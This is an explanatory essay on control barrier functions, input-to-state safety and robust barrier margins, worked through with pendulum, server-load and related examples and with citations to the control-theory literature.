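# Input-to-state safety and robust barrier margins when people, markets and software are the disturbance

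## Safe sets, barrier functions and outside disturbances

In control theory, a barrier function is a mathematical test for whether a moving system will stay inside a set of permitted states. Engineers have used it on cars that must keep their distance from the car ahead, on quadrotors and on walking robots. The test uses a model of the system, and every model leaves something out, such as a gust of wind, a worn brake or a driver who cuts in. A disturbance is any influence on the state that the controller does not choose. Two extensions of the theory, robust barrier functions and input-to-state safety, describe how much of the safety guarantee remains when disturbances act on the system. Both need a number for the largest disturbance that can occur.

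For a truck, physics helps to supply that number. The same mathematics applies to trading programs, shared computers and software agents, which are also controlled systems. But they are disturbed mostly by other people's choices, price moves and other programs, and no law of physics sets a useful limit on the size of those disturbances.

### The safe set and the barrier condition

Let x be the state of the system, the list of numbers that describes it at one moment. The safe set contains the states that the designer permits. The designer defines it with a function h that is positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside, so the safe set is all x with h(x) ≥ 0. The set is forward invariant if a system that starts in it stays in it for all later time, and "safe" in this literature means only that. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the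 usage to Leslie Lamport's 1977 work on the correctness of computer programs, where safety meant that bad things do not happen. Liveness is the separate property that good things do happen, so a controller can be safe without ever doing anything useful.

The basic result dates from the 1940s, when the mathematician Mitio Nagumo showed that, for a smooth h whose slope does not vanish on the edge, the set is forward invariant exactly when dh/dt ≥ 0 wherever h = 0, meaning that h is not falling at any point of the edge. This condition is enough to check a system that already has a controller, but it is hard to design a controller from it because it places no requirement on the interior. A controller that acts only at the edge has to switch abruptly and may chatter back and forth. Early work on barrier functions instead required dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere, which means that the system can never move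 closer to the edge.

Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, relaxed this to the condition that the field now uses:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is any continuous, strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. It limits how fast the state may approach the edge of the set. Deep inside the set, h is large and may fall quickly, while near the edge it may fall only slowly. On the edge α(h) is zero, so the condition reduces to Nagumo's, which is enough to prove forward invariance. The paper also proves a converse for closed and bounded sets: if such a set is forward invariant, then some α exists for which the condition holds inside it. For these sets, then, the relaxed condition does not rule out any system that is in fact safe.

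Outside the set, −α(h) is positive, so the condition forces h to rise. Ames and colleagues stress in their 2019 survey that this is useful in practice, because noise or model error may push a real system out of the set, and the same controller then drives it back.

The usual choice is a straight line, α(h) = a·h with a positive constant a, as in the filter in *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026). The constant can be tuned, and *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes its range for a controller that acts in discrete steps. At one end the filter only checks that the next state is still in the set, and at the other it intervenes early and damps every approach to the edge.

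### Control barrier functions and the safety filter

Most of the theory assumes a system of the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the control, f is the drift (what the system does if left alone) and g describes how the control pushes on the state. The rate of change of h then splits into two parts:

dh/dt = L_f h + L_g h · u

The Lie derivative L_f h is the rate at which h changes when the state follows only the drift, and the Lie derivative L_g h is how much each unit of control adds to that rate. A control barrier function (CBF) is an h for which, at every state, some available u satisfies the barrier condition.

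If the control can be arbitrarily large, only states where L_g h = 0 need checking. There the control has no immediate effect on h, so the drift has to satisfy the condition by itself. Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, work through the example of an inverted pendulum, a rod that balances on a motor. The natural safe set is an ellipse that limits the angle and the angular velocity. It fails the check because, when the rod is momentarily at rest at its largest permitted angle, neither torque nor anything else changes h at first order. Adding one term that tilts the ellipse fixes the problem. A designer therefore cannot use just any desirable region as the safe set, because the region has to suit what the system can do.

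With a valid CBF in hand, the designer can wrap a safety filter around any existing controller. The filter takes the proposed action, passes it unchanged if it meets the barrier condition, and otherwise replaces it with the nearest action that does. Formally it solves a small optimisation problem at each moment:

minimise |u − u_proposed|² subject to L_f h + L_g h · u ≥ −α(h)

The objective is quadratic and the constraint is linear in u, so this is a quadratic program, which computers solve very quickly. When there is only one control, no solver is needed because the answer is the smaller (or larger) of two numbers. In the pendulum simulation, Alan and colleagues' initial controller balanced the rod, but the rod left the safe set on the way. With the filter, the rod stayed inside.

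### A shared server

A server makes a simpler example than a pendulum. Let x be its load, with a limit of 100 units, so that h = 100 − x is the room left. An agent (here, a program that submits jobs) adds load at a rate u, everyone else adds load at a rate d, and

dx/dt = u + d

The agent can also shed load, in which case u is negative. Take α(h) = a·h with a = 0.5 per minute, and suppose at first that nobody else uses the machine. The server has no drift, so L_f h = 0, and each unit of added load removes one unit of room, so L_g h = −1. The barrier condition becomes −u ≥ −0.5h, or

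u ≤ 0.5h

and the filter is "the smaller of what the agent proposes and 0.5h". With 60 units of room the agent may add up to 30 units a minute, and with 4 units of room it may add 2.

Suppose the agent always proposes more than this limit, so u = 0.5h at every moment. Then dh/dt = −0.5h, and the room shrinks exponentially as h(t) = h(0)·e^(−0.5t). It halves about every 1.4 minutes but never reaches zero, so the load approaches 100 without passing it, however much the agent proposes.

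Now let the other users in. Suppose that they add or remove at most δ = 10 units a minute, and leave the filter as it was. It still reacts to the measured load, but it takes no account of what the others are about to add. The room now obeys

dh/dt = −0.5h − d ≥ −0.5h − 10

The right-hand side is zero at h = −20. Above that value the others can still push h down; at that value the agent is shedding 10 units a minute, which exactly offsets the most that the others can add. So the load can climb to 120, an overrun of δ/a = 10/0.5 = 20 units. For a start at 40 units of load, with the others adding 10 units a minute throughout, the figures are:

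| Minutes | Load, nobody else | Load, others add 10 a minute | Agent's rate u in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | +30 |
| 1 | 63.6 | 71.5 | +14.3 |
| 2 | 77.9 | 90.6 | +4.7 |
| 5 | 95.1 | 113.4 | −6.7 |
| 10 | 99.6 | 119.5 | −9.7 |

The load crosses 100 and leaves the safe set after about 2.8 minutes, even though the filter works as designed at every step. Alan and colleagues found the same in simulation. When they applied an unmodelled torque of up to 0.75 newton-metres to their pendulum, it strayed well outside the ellipse under the plain filter.

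The server's overrun is bounded. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (Kolathaya and Ames, 2018) shows that, for a linear α, the general bound is the disturbance's effect on dh/dt divided by the constant a. The paper also gives a system with no such bound. Its state follows dx/dt = −x + x²u and must stay at or below 2. With u = 0 the system is safe because x decays. But if a constant disturbance of 1 is added to the control and x starts at 2, x grows without limit, because the disturbance is multiplied by x². The server's overrun stays bounded because a unit of outside load adds one unit whether the machine is empty or full.

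The example also assumes that the agent can shed load as fast as the filter demands. If it could shed only 5 units a minute, it would reach that limit at a load of 110. The others would still be adding 10 units a minute, so the load would climb by 5 units a minute for as long as they kept adding work. The agent also needs enough work to remove. Just under eight minutes into the run above, it has taken back everything it added, and from then on it holds the load under 120 only by removing work that was there before it started. Control limits weaken the general theory in the same way. Cohen, Ong and Ames (2026) note in *Input-to-State Safe Backstepping* that once the control has a maximum, checking the states where L_g h = 0 is still necessary but no longer sufficient.

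### Where a disturbance enters

On the server, u and d appear together in the same equation, so if the agent knew d, it could cancel it exactly by adding that much less. A disturbance is matched if it enters through the same channel as the control, as d does here, and unmatched otherwise.

A small change to the server example lets the disturbance reach the load before the control does. Suppose the agent cannot directly set the rate r at which it submits jobs and can only control how fast r changes. The rate is now part of the state, with dx/dt = r + d and dr/dt = u. Other people's load affects x immediately, but the agent's decision changes r first and x only through r, so x may leave the safe set before a correction takes effect. *Disturbance Observer-based Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2022) treats longer chains of this kind, in which the disturbance enters at the first link and the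 control at the last. *Disturbance rejection control barrier functions* (2025) describes where the disturbance enters by its "disturbance relative degree", the number of times one must differentiate the barrier function before d appears. In the modified server, d appears after one differentiation and u only after two.

Whether a disturbance is matched determines how much new work the designer faces. Cohen and colleagues show that when it is matched, the disturbance cannot directly change h in any state where the control cannot. A CBF built for the undisturbed system then generally still works as the basis of a robust one. With an unmatched disturbance, there can be states where the disturbance directly changes h and the control cannot, and the designer has to construct a different barrier function. In the modified server this is true of every state, since L_g h = 0 throughout. Many disturbances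 from people and software are probably unmatched, because whoever runs the controller acts through an order, a request or a queue, while the others act on the quantity itself.

The disturbance's behavior near the edge of the safe set also matters. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016) distinguish disturbances that vanish as the state reaches the edge from those that do not, in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*. If the other users added less load as the server filled, and none at 100, the plain filter would keep the load under 100 with no correction. If they keep adding load, only a larger set is invariant, and its size grows with the disturbance.

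### Jumps and probabilities

The bound of 10 units a minute applies to a rate, which can change suddenly because the usual theorems require only that d be bounded and piecewise continuous. But the bound excludes a 30-unit job that lands all at once, since the rate is infinite at that instant and no δ covers it. If such a job arrives when the load is 99, the load jumps to 129. The filter then sheds load and needs about three and a half minutes to get back to within 5 units of the limit. Changing a alters the speed of the recovery but not the size of the jump, which only capacity left free beforehand could have absorbed.

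The same average load can cause a larger overrun when it arrives in bursts. If the others add 10 units a minute as a steady stream, the overrun is at most 20. If they add one 10-unit job every minute, the peak overrun gradually rises to about 25, and with one 30-unit job every three minutes it reaches about 39. For jumps, it makes more sense to work in discrete steps and bound how far h can drop unexpectedly in a single step. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) includes such a bound among its assumptions.

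Their paper mainly bounds the exit probability, the chance that the system leaves the safe set at some point within a stated number of steps. Such a bound is still possible when nobody can name a largest disturbance, only a distribution. If that distribution is Gaussian, a disturbance of any size can occur, so forward invariance generally fails, as *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025) points out. Cosner and colleagues give a simple example in which the next state is the control plus a Gaussian disturbance with standard deviation 1, and the state must stay between −1 and 1. Even with the best possible control, which is zero, the chance of leaving is at least 30% at each step and about 97% over ten steps.

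Cosner and colleagues prefer this because planning for the worst case makes a controller cautious against adversarial disturbances that they consider uncommon in practice. That seems right for a robot on uneven ground, but less obviously so where the disturbance comes from people or programs with their own goals. An exit probability is also only as accurate as the disturbance distribution used to calculate it.

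### The form of every guarantee

All the results for disturbances of bounded size have the same form. If the disturbance stays within δ at every moment, and the system starts inside a certain set, then it stays inside that set. For the plain filter on the server, the set is every load up to 120, which is the enlarged set that input-to-state safety describes. A filter that subtracts the worst case from what it permits can hold the original limit of 100. Both guarantees assume that the disturbance stays within δ, and neither theorem provides evidence that it will. Alan and colleagues call finding the bound an important step of the control design, and they could find it for their truck by driving it and measuring how far the braking system departed from its commands. On the server, δ = 10 is a claim about what other users will do. If they add 15 units a minute, the load under the plain filter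 goes to 130, even though the derivation is still valid.

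## Input-to-state safety and the size of an overrun

Under the plain filter, the server's load could climb to 120. Engineers usually deal with such an overrun by aiming short of the real limit. Kolathaya and Ames mention a lane-keeping system that crossed its lane limits because of small sensing errors, and flying robots that collided because of delays. Engineers added buffers in such cases, but they had no method for calculating how large a buffer should be.

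Input-to-state safety (ISSf) relates the size of the overrun to the size of the disturbance. It also gives the designer a term that reduces the overrun when added to the barrier condition.

### From stability to safety

The idea comes from the theory of stability, which studies whether a system settles at a chosen point or set. Eduardo Sontag developed input-to-state stability from 1989 onwards. *Safety Margins of Inverse Optimal ISSf Controllers* (Lyu, Hong and colleagues, 2025) gives the formal definition, which limits the system's distance from the target set to the sum of two terms. One depends on the starting distance and fades to zero with time, and the other depends on the largest disturbance. A small disturbance can therefore keep the system only a small distance from the set.

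Xu and colleagues found a similar tolerance in barrier functions. Romdlony and Jayawardhana then introduced input-to-state safety in 2016 for systems that must avoid a set of unsafe states. Kolathaya and Ames redefined it in 2018 in terms of the set the system must stay in, as is standard in work on control barrier functions.

In their version, a safe set is input-to-state safe if there is a function γ, with γ(0) = 0 and strictly increasing, such that the enlarged set

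h(x) + γ(δ) ≥ 0

is forward invariant whenever the disturbance stays within δ. The overrun then never exceeds γ(δ), and with no disturbance the enlarged set is just the safe set. The plain filter on the server already meets this definition with γ(δ) = 2δ.

Kolathaya and Ames define input-to-state safety only for disturbances below some maximum size. The definition can extend to disturbances of any size, but they find that version less interesting because a large disturbance gives an enlarged set that reaches far into the unsafe states.

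Krstic (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Safety Filters*, objects to the word "input", which in control theory normally means what the controller chooses but here means the disturbance. He thinks "input-to-state stability" has already caused enough confusion of this kind, and he proposes "disturbance-to-state safety" instead. He also points out that work on non-overshooting control had produced controllers with this property in 2006. The older name is still used, including in the title of the 2025 "ISSf" paper that Krstic co-wrote.

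His definition also includes the starting point, so it covers a system that starts outside the enlarged set. It requires h(t) to be at least a term that begins at h(0) and fades to zero, minus a term that depends on the largest disturbance so far. If the server starts at a load of 140 and the others add at most 10 units a minute, the plain filter brings the load to within 5 units of 120 in about 2.8 minutes.

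### A safe controller that fails

Kolathaya and Ames's system dx/dt = −x + x²u, with the limit x ≤ 2, is safe when u = 0 but not input-to-state safe. Under a constant disturbance u = 1, a state that starts at 2 goes to infinity within 0.7 time units. Starting well inside the safe set does not help much, since any state that starts above 1 also goes to infinity.

Their remedy is the control u = L_g h, which here equals −x². It pushes hardest where the disturbance has the most leverage. The barrier function is h = 2 − x, so

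dh/dt = x + x⁴ − x²d = x + (x² − d/2)² − d²/4 ≥ x − d²/4

We can drop the square in the last step because it is never negative. Since x = 2 − h, the right-hand side is at least −h − d²/4, so h cannot fall below −d²/4. For a disturbance of 1, this means x stays at or below 2.25.

The state stays far below this guaranteed limit. At x = 2, the new control gives dx/dt = −18 + 4d, so only a disturbance above 4.5 can push the state over the original limit of 2. For a constant disturbance of 100, the state settles near 10, while the guaranteed limit is 2,502.

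The remedy also has a side effect. If x starts below −1, the control −x² drives it to minus infinity even with no disturbance, whereas u = 0 would have brought it back to zero. The definition of safety allows this because the function h = 2 − x limits x only from above.

A plain filter can fail even without such strong amplification of the disturbance. In a second example from Kolathaya and Ames, dx/dt = −arctan(x) + u and x must stay between −2 and 2, with h = 4 − x². For their choice of α, the drift satisfies the barrier condition by itself, even outside the set, so the plain filter does not act. But the drift pulls x back at a rate below π/2, or about 1.6, so a constant disturbance of 10 makes x grow without bound. With the extra ISSf term, the filter pulls back harder the further out the state goes, and the overrun stays bounded.

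### The general proof

The same algebra works for any system with a matched disturbance. Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions*, write the strengthened barrier condition as

L_f h + L_g h · u ≥ −α(h) + |L_g h|²/ε

where ε is a positive constant that the designer chooses. An h for which some available control always satisfies this condition is an input-to-state safe control barrier function, or ISSf-CBF. (In the 2018 paper ε multiplies the extra term instead of dividing it, so a larger ε there means more caution, and here it means less.)

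Take α(h) = a·h and let the disturbance act. At worst, it lowers dh/dt by |L_g h|·δ, which gives

dh/dt ≥ −a·h + |L_g h|²/ε − |L_g h|·δ

Completing the square turns the last two terms into

(|L_g h|/√ε − √ε·δ/2)² − εδ²/4

Dropping the square leaves dh/dt ≥ −a·h − εδ²/4. The right-hand side is zero at h = −εδ²/(4a), and below that value it is positive, so h can fall no further. The overrun is therefore at most

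γ(δ) = εδ²/(4a)

The result no longer depends on L_g h. The added term grows with the square of L_g h, while the harm the disturbance can do grows only in proportion to L_g h, so the added term outweighs the harm wherever L_g h is large. This is why the method can handle the x² in the first example.

The disturbance bound δ does not appear in the strengthened condition either, so an engineer can choose ε and run the filter without knowing how large the disturbances will be. But the engineer still needs δ to calculate how far the system may overrun.

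### Three settings on the server

On the server L_g h = −1, so the extra term is 1/ε and the filter becomes

u ≤ 0.5h − 1/ε

Suppose again that the agent always proposes more than the filter permits. If nobody else uses the machine, the load stops rising when 0.5h = 1/ε, which leaves a reserve of 2/ε units of permitted room unused. If others add 10 units a minute without pause, h settles at 2(1/ε − 10) instead.

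| Setting | Filter | Reserve when d = 0 | Guaranteed overrun limit, δ = 10 | True worst overrun, δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain filter | u ≤ 0.5h | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| ε = 0.4 | u ≤ 0.5h − 2.5 | 5 | 20 | 15 |
| ε = 0.2 | u ≤ 0.5h − 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| ε = 0.1 | u ≤ 0.5h − 10 | 20 | 5 | 0 |

The guaranteed limit matches the true one at ε = 0.2 and is 5 units of load too high at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.4. The difference comes from the squared term dropped in the proof, which is zero only when |L_g h| = εδ/2. On this server, that happens at ε = 0.2. At the other two settings, the term equals 2.5 units a minute, and dividing it by a = 0.5 gives the 5-unit difference.

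For ε above 0.4 the formula gives a higher limit than the plain filter's 20, even though the extra term always reduces the actual overrun. A designer who knows that L_g h is constant is better off calculating (δ − 1/ε)/a directly. The formula is useful when L_g h varies with the state, as it does in most mechanical systems.

At ε = 0.1 the load can reach the limit of 100 but not pass it. Cohen and colleagues prove more generally that, for a matched disturbance, the original safe set stays invariant if |L_g h| is greater than εδ everywhere on its edge. On the server, this condition requires ε to be below 0.1. Their bound on the overrun is εδ²/(2a) in the simplest case, twice the bound above, because they drop half of the added term before completing the square.

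All of these figures depend on δ = 10. If the others add 15 units a minute, the load reaches 110 with ε = 0.1 and 120 with ε = 0.2. Both are still below the 130 that the plain filter would allow. But with ε = 0.2, a machine sized for the worst case of 110 in the table would be 10 units short.

Alan and colleagues suggest another way to protect the real limit: applying the method to a smaller set, so that the overrun stays within the real limit. With ε = 0.2, the designer could set the filter's limit to 90, and the load would stay at or under 100. The undisturbed load would settle at 80, as it does with ε = 0.1 and a stated limit of 100, so neither method saves room over the other on this server.

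### Concentrating the margin near the edge

With a constant ε, the controller can be as cautious in the middle of the safe set as at the edge. Alan and colleagues show this in a system with two states, dx₁/dt = −x₂ and dx₂/dt = u + d, where h = x₁ − x₂ and the disturbance d swings between −3 and 3. Their original controller brings the undisturbed system to rest at the intended point, x₁ = 1. Adding the ISSf term with ε = 0.1 limits the guaranteed overrun to only 0.225, but their equations then put the resting point at x₁ = 11, even with no disturbance.

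Their solution, tunable ISSf, lets ε depend on h. They use ε(h) = ε₀·e^(λh), with λ ≥ 0, so that ε is large deep inside the set, where the extra term almost vanishes, and small near the edge and beyond it. The proof goes through as before, provided that ε never decreases as h grows. The edge of the enlarged set is now the value h* that solves

h* = −ε(h*)·δ²/(4a)

In the two-state example, setting ε₀ = e^(−2) and λ = 2 guarantees an overrun of at most about 0.20, a slightly better bound than before. The undisturbed system rests at about x₁ = 1.4.

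In their 2022 paper, Alan and colleagues apply the method to a full-size truck and to their pendulum. The pendulum's rod weighs 2 kilograms and is 1 metre long, and a is 0.2 per second. A disturbance torque of 0.75 newton-metres acts for five seconds, stops for five, and then acts in the opposite direction for five. They calculate h* for three pairs of parameters. The last three columns below follow from their formula and show how strong the factor 1/ε is at different places.

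| ε₀ | λ | h* | 1/ε, rod upright and still (h = 1) | 1/ε on the edge of the safe set (h = 0) | 1/ε on the edge of the enlarged set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0 | −0.1 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 0.5 | 12 | −0.1 | 0.00001 | 2 | 6.9 |
| 4 | 3 | −0.55 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 1.3 |

The top two rows have nearly the same guarantee because h* depends only on the value of ε at the edge of the enlarged set. The second setting is gentler everywhere further in. The values of h have no units, but they correspond to angles when the rod is momentarily at rest. The safe set then ends at 14.3 degrees, and the enlarged set ends at about 15 degrees in the top two rows and about 18 in the bottom row.

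In simulation, both settings with h* = −0.1 kept the rod inside the original ellipse, which is better than they guaranteed. The constant setting pushed the rod towards upright more directly, while the tunable one let it come closer to the edge.

The server benefits in the same way. With λ = 0.1 and ε₀ about 0.54, the filter is u ≤ 0.5h − 1.84·e^(−0.1h). The guaranteed and the true worst overrun are both still 10 units, as with the constant ε = 0.2, but the reserve falls from 10 units to about 2.8. The drawback is that the exponential term grows quickly outside the set, so the agent must shed load much faster after a large overrun. If a 30-unit job arrives when the load is 99, the tunable filter requires the agent to shed 48 units a minute, while the constant one requires about 20. An agent that cannot shed load that fast has a weaker guarantee than the formula implies.

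Krstic's filter keeps no reserve margin inside the safe set. It estimates the size of the disturbance from the current overrun and adds a correction only once the state is outside. The designer chooses a function ρ that sets the overrun allowed for a given disturbance, and the filter subtracts ρ⁻¹(overrun) from what it would otherwise permit. To hold the server's overrun to half the disturbance, for example, the filter leaves u ≤ 0.5h unchanged up to a load of 100 and subtracts twice the overrun from that bound at higher loads. If the others add 10 units a minute, the guaranteed limit is 105 and the load settles at 104.

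On these numbers, Krstic's filter does better than every row of the server table except ε = 0.1, and it sacrifices no capacity in quiet periods. It is probably the better choice when the limit is soft and a brief excess only slows the machine. But under this filter a steady disturbance always pushes the load some way past 100, so it is unsuitable if the server crashes at 101. The steeper response also assumes that the agent can measure the load and shed work without delay.

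### Optimal filters and errors in the control's strength

An ordinary safety filter picks the permitted action nearest to the proposed one at each moment, without considering what happens later. Krstic shows that this is not optimal over an unlimited time horizon, but that multiplying the filter's correction by two or more makes it optimal in a certain sense. This is called inverse optimality because the designer starts with the controller and then constructs a score that the controller maximises. The score rewards a large h and penalises departures from the proposed action.

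On the server, the doubled filter leaves more of the machine idle when the agent proposes a higher rate. Suppose that nobody else is using the machine and the agent proposes 30 units a minute. With 40 units of room, the plain filter cuts this by 10, to 20, and the doubled filter cuts it by 20, to 10. Under the doubled filter, the load stops rising at 70. If the agent proposes 50 units a minute instead, the load stops at 50. This happens because the penalty for departing from a proposal becomes lighter as the proposal becomes more dangerous. That weighting follows from the filter and nobody chose it for its own sake, so "optimal" is a weaker recommendation here than it sounds.

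When there are disturbances, Krstic models the problem as a game in which an opponent chooses the disturbance and is penalized for its size. For one of his filters, the opponent's best strategy is to do nothing while the state is inside the safe set. A person trying to overload a server would have no reason to wait until it had left the safe set.

The better argument for these filters is that they tolerate errors in the strength of the control. ISSf covers disturbances added to the control, but a system may also carry out only part of each command. If the server executed only half of every command from the agent, the worst overrun with ε = 0.2 would rise from 10 units to 30. Lyu and colleagues study such errors using the gain margin, the range of factors by which the control can be multiplied without losing safety. In ordinary stability theory, optimal controllers have a gain margin from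 one half to infinity.

Lyu and colleagues find that inverse optimal safety filters do not always inherit this margin. Without disturbances, the result depends on which way the drift and the proposed action push the state at the edge of the safe set. If both push outward, the full margin holds. If the drift pushes outward but the proposed action pushes inward, the proof covers only increases in strength. If the drift pushes inward and the proposed action outward, it covers only decreases, down to one half. Even within these ranges, they show only that the system returns to the safe set from nearby, so a large disturbance could still push it too far out to return. They restore the full margin in every case, with or without disturbances, by using more control effort.

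The same paper also proves that, for a closed and bounded safe set and a system whose solutions exist for all time, the system is both input-to-state safe and input-to-state stable with respect to that set exactly when an ISSf barrier function exists. Barrier functions are therefore general enough to cover every such system with both properties, but the theorem does not provide a way to find them.

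### When the disturbance arrives before the control

In the modified server, where the agent controls only how fast its submission rate r changes, L_g h is zero everywhere, so the term |L_g h|²/ε is also zero and the method above adds nothing. Cohen and colleagues deal with such unmatched disturbances in two steps.

One variant replaces L_g h in the extra term with L_w h, the rate at which each unit of disturbance changes h. This puts the margin where the disturbance acts. It also lets the filter raise the constant a when the state is inside the safe set, which is known as optimal decay. The designer then has to check the strengthened condition only on the edge of the safe set and outside it.

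This still leaves the problem that the control does not affect h directly, which they solve with backstepping. The designer pretends at first that r is the control and works out a safe rate k for each load. On the server with ε = 0.2, k is 0.5(100 − x) − 5, or strictly speaking a hair less. The designer then builds a new barrier function that subtracts a penalty when the real rate differs from the safe one:

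h = (100 − x) − (r − k)²/(2μ)

Here μ is a positive constant. The control changes r, so it now changes h directly, except when r already equals k. When r equals k, the penalty is zero and the rate is safe by design.

With μ = 10, the new safe set allows any rate between −15 and 25 at a load of 80, because the agent still has time to adjust. At a load of 95 the range narrows to between −12.5 and 7.5, and at 100 the only permitted rate is −5. The penalty is symmetric, so at a load of 80 the function also classifies a rate of −20 as unsafe, even though shedding work quickly does not overload a server. For δ = 10 and the simplest choice of constants, the theorem guarantees that the load stays at or below 120, the same limit as for the original server at this ε.

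One can repeat the construction for longer chains, and Cohen and colleagues extend it to systems like quadrotors, which have to tilt before their thrust points the right way. They test it in simulation on a pendulum and a planar quadrotor. Every link in the chain needs its own equation, and the control must be able to move the last link in any direction. These requirements are reasonable for a rotor, but the equation is harder to write when the link is a request that an administrator may approve, delay or ignore.

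## Robust barrier functions that hold the original limit

Input-to-state safety lets the state pass the limit and bounds how far past it the state can go. This is not enough for a server that crashes at a load of 101, which needs a filter that keeps the load at or under 100 whatever the other users do within their bound. A robust barrier function does this by including the worst-case disturbance in the barrier condition.

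### The worst-case condition

Freire, Jafarpour and Nicotra (2026), in *Robust Dynamic Safety Margins are Robust Control Barrier Functions*, call h a robust control barrier function if, at every state in the safe set, some available control u satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −α(h) for every admissible disturbance d

The controller must choose u first, and that choice must work against every d. Because the disturbance enters dh/dt linearly, the filter can replace these infinitely many constraints with a single one for the most harmful d. When d lies in an interval, a short formula usually gives that value. More complicated ranges may need a small optimisation at each step.

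On the server, the others contribute −d to dh/dt, and the worst they can contribute is −10. The condition becomes −u − 10 ≥ −0.5h, or

u ≤ 0.5h − 10

This is the same rule as the ISSf filter with ε = 0.1, so the load never passes 100 while the others stay within their bound. The reserve is again 20 units when they are idle. If they are removing 10 units a minute, the reserve settles at 40 units, because the filter still allows for them to start adding 10 units a minute at any moment.

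ISSf limits the overrun for any δ, whereas the worst-case theorem guarantees no overrun for disturbances up to the δ written into the rule, but gives no guarantee for larger ones. Freire and colleagues say that ISSf can generally be less conservative but tends to allow small violations, which may be unacceptable in safety-critical applications.

On the server, the choice between the worst-case filter and the ISSf filter makes no practical difference, because L_g h is the same at every load. Where L_g h varies, the filters behave differently, because the worst-case filter subtracts |L_g h|·δ and the ISSf filter subtracts |L_g h|²/ε.

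### Disturbances larger than planned

Kolathaya and Ames's system dx/dt = −x + x²u, with the limit x ≤ 2, shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the disturbance adds to the control, the designer plans for δ = 1, and a = 1. The worst-case filter is then u ≤ 2/x² − 1, which keeps x at or below 2 under a constant disturbance of 1. But if the disturbance is 1.5, 50% above the planned bound, x goes from 2 to infinity in about 1.2 time units.

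Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, combine the two filters to avoid this. They strengthen the barrier condition by a robustness function ρ of y = |L_g h|, for which the simplest choice is

ρ(y) = γ₁y + γ₂y²

with γ₁ and γ₂ both positive. The linear term cancels the first γ₁ units of disturbance completely. The quadratic term deals with the rest as in the ISSf proof, by completing the square, but with δ − γ₁ in place of δ. For a linear α the overrun is therefore zero if δ ≤ γ₁, and otherwise at most

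(δ − γ₁)²/(4γ₂a)

γ₁ determines how large a disturbance the original safe set can withstand, and γ₂ determines how fast the set grows once the disturbance exceeds that size. Other robustness functions also work, provided that ρ(y) is at least some fixed positive multiple of y and that ρ(y) − yd is bounded below for every d.

The table shows where x settles in the example when the controller always proposes more than the filter permits.

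| Terms in the filter | d = 0 | d = 1 | d = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear only (γ₁ = 1) | 1.00 | 2.00 | grows without limit |
| Quadratic only (γ₂ = 0.1) | 1.50 | 2.98 | 3.71 |
| Both | 0.97 | 1.50 | 2.16 |

With both terms, the guaranteed limit at d = 1.5 is 2.625, and the state stops at 2.16. When there is no disturbance, adding the quadratic term only slightly lowers the value at which x settles, from 1.00 to 0.97. I see no good reason to use the linear term alone for a system whose L_g h grows with the state.

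As with ISSf, the filter does not contain δ. The designer needs δ only to work out which guarantee applies. If the control can be arbitrarily large, any ordinary CBF also satisfies the stronger condition, so the designer does not need to find a new h.

Nanayakkara and colleagues developed the method mainly for controllers that measure the state inaccurately. Such a controller chooses its action based on the wrong state, so the measurement error acts like a disturbance on the control. On the server, a meter that reads 4 units too low makes the agent's permitted rate 2 units a minute too high. Under u ≤ 0.5h − 10, the load could then reach 104. To hold the limit at 100, the designer would have to subtract 12 instead of 10.

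In one of their simulations, a wheeled robot has to stay in a corridor while it follows a path that swings outside. The measurement error always makes the robot seem further inside than it is. The plain filter and the filter with only the quadratic term both let the robot leave the corridor at errors as small as 0.1. With both terms, the robot stayed inside as long as the error was below some threshold. But with γ₁ = γ₂ = 2 and an error of 0.1, it stayed near the middle instead of following the path. Large values of γ₁ and γ₂ can also make the control change sharply with the measured state, so that a small measurement error causes a large error in the action.

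### When the control is too weak

The worst-case filter requires the agent to shed 10 units a minute at the edge of the safe set. If the agent can shed only 5, the filter has no permitted action once 0.5h − 10 falls below −5, which happens at any load above 90. *Disturbance rejection control barrier functions* notes more generally that a large disturbance bound may leave the quadratic program without a solution.

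As under the plain filter, the load then climbs by 5 units a minute for as long as the others keep adding 10. A larger reserve only delays the overrun. A reserve of 20 units lasts four minutes, and even an empty machine lasts only 20 minutes. In general, if the agent can shed at most s units a minute and s is less than δ, a reserve of R units lasts R/(δ − s) minutes.

A reserve can still cover a surge of limited length. If the others never add more than 10 units a minute for longer than eight minutes, 40 units are enough for one surge. The agent then needs eight quiet minutes to rebuild the reserve before the next surge. The designer must now rely on two assumptions about the other users instead of one, and must know both how long their surges last and how far apart they come.

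A better barrier function would not help against the persistent inflow. A set is robust control invariant if every state in it has an available control that keeps the system inside the set against every admissible disturbance. Freire and colleagues prove that a robust CBF certifies such a set, under a mild condition on the set's boundary. They also prove a converse for closed and bounded sets where the safe control can vary continuously with the state. With s = 5 and δ = 10, no set of loads at or below 100 is robust control invariant, so no barrier function can certify one.

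### Finding a set that limited control can hold

On the original server, the agent either can match the inflow or cannot. The modified server, where the agent controls only how fast its submission rate r changes, has more interesting intermediate cases. Suppose that r can change by at most 20 units a minute in each minute, and that it can go as low as −10 and stay there. If r is now 10 and the others add 10, the load is rising by 20 units a minute. The agent needs one minute to bring r down to −10, and during that minute the load rises by another 10 units. The general requirement, for r above −10, is

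100 − x ≥ (r + 10)²/40

The agent needs more room at higher rates, just as a faster car needs a longer stopping distance. At r = 30 it needs 40 units, but it would need only 22.5 without the other users. The states that satisfy this inequality form a robust control invariant set. This set is smaller than the set of all loads up to 100, because an agent at a load of 95 and a rate of 30 can't stop before the load passes 100.

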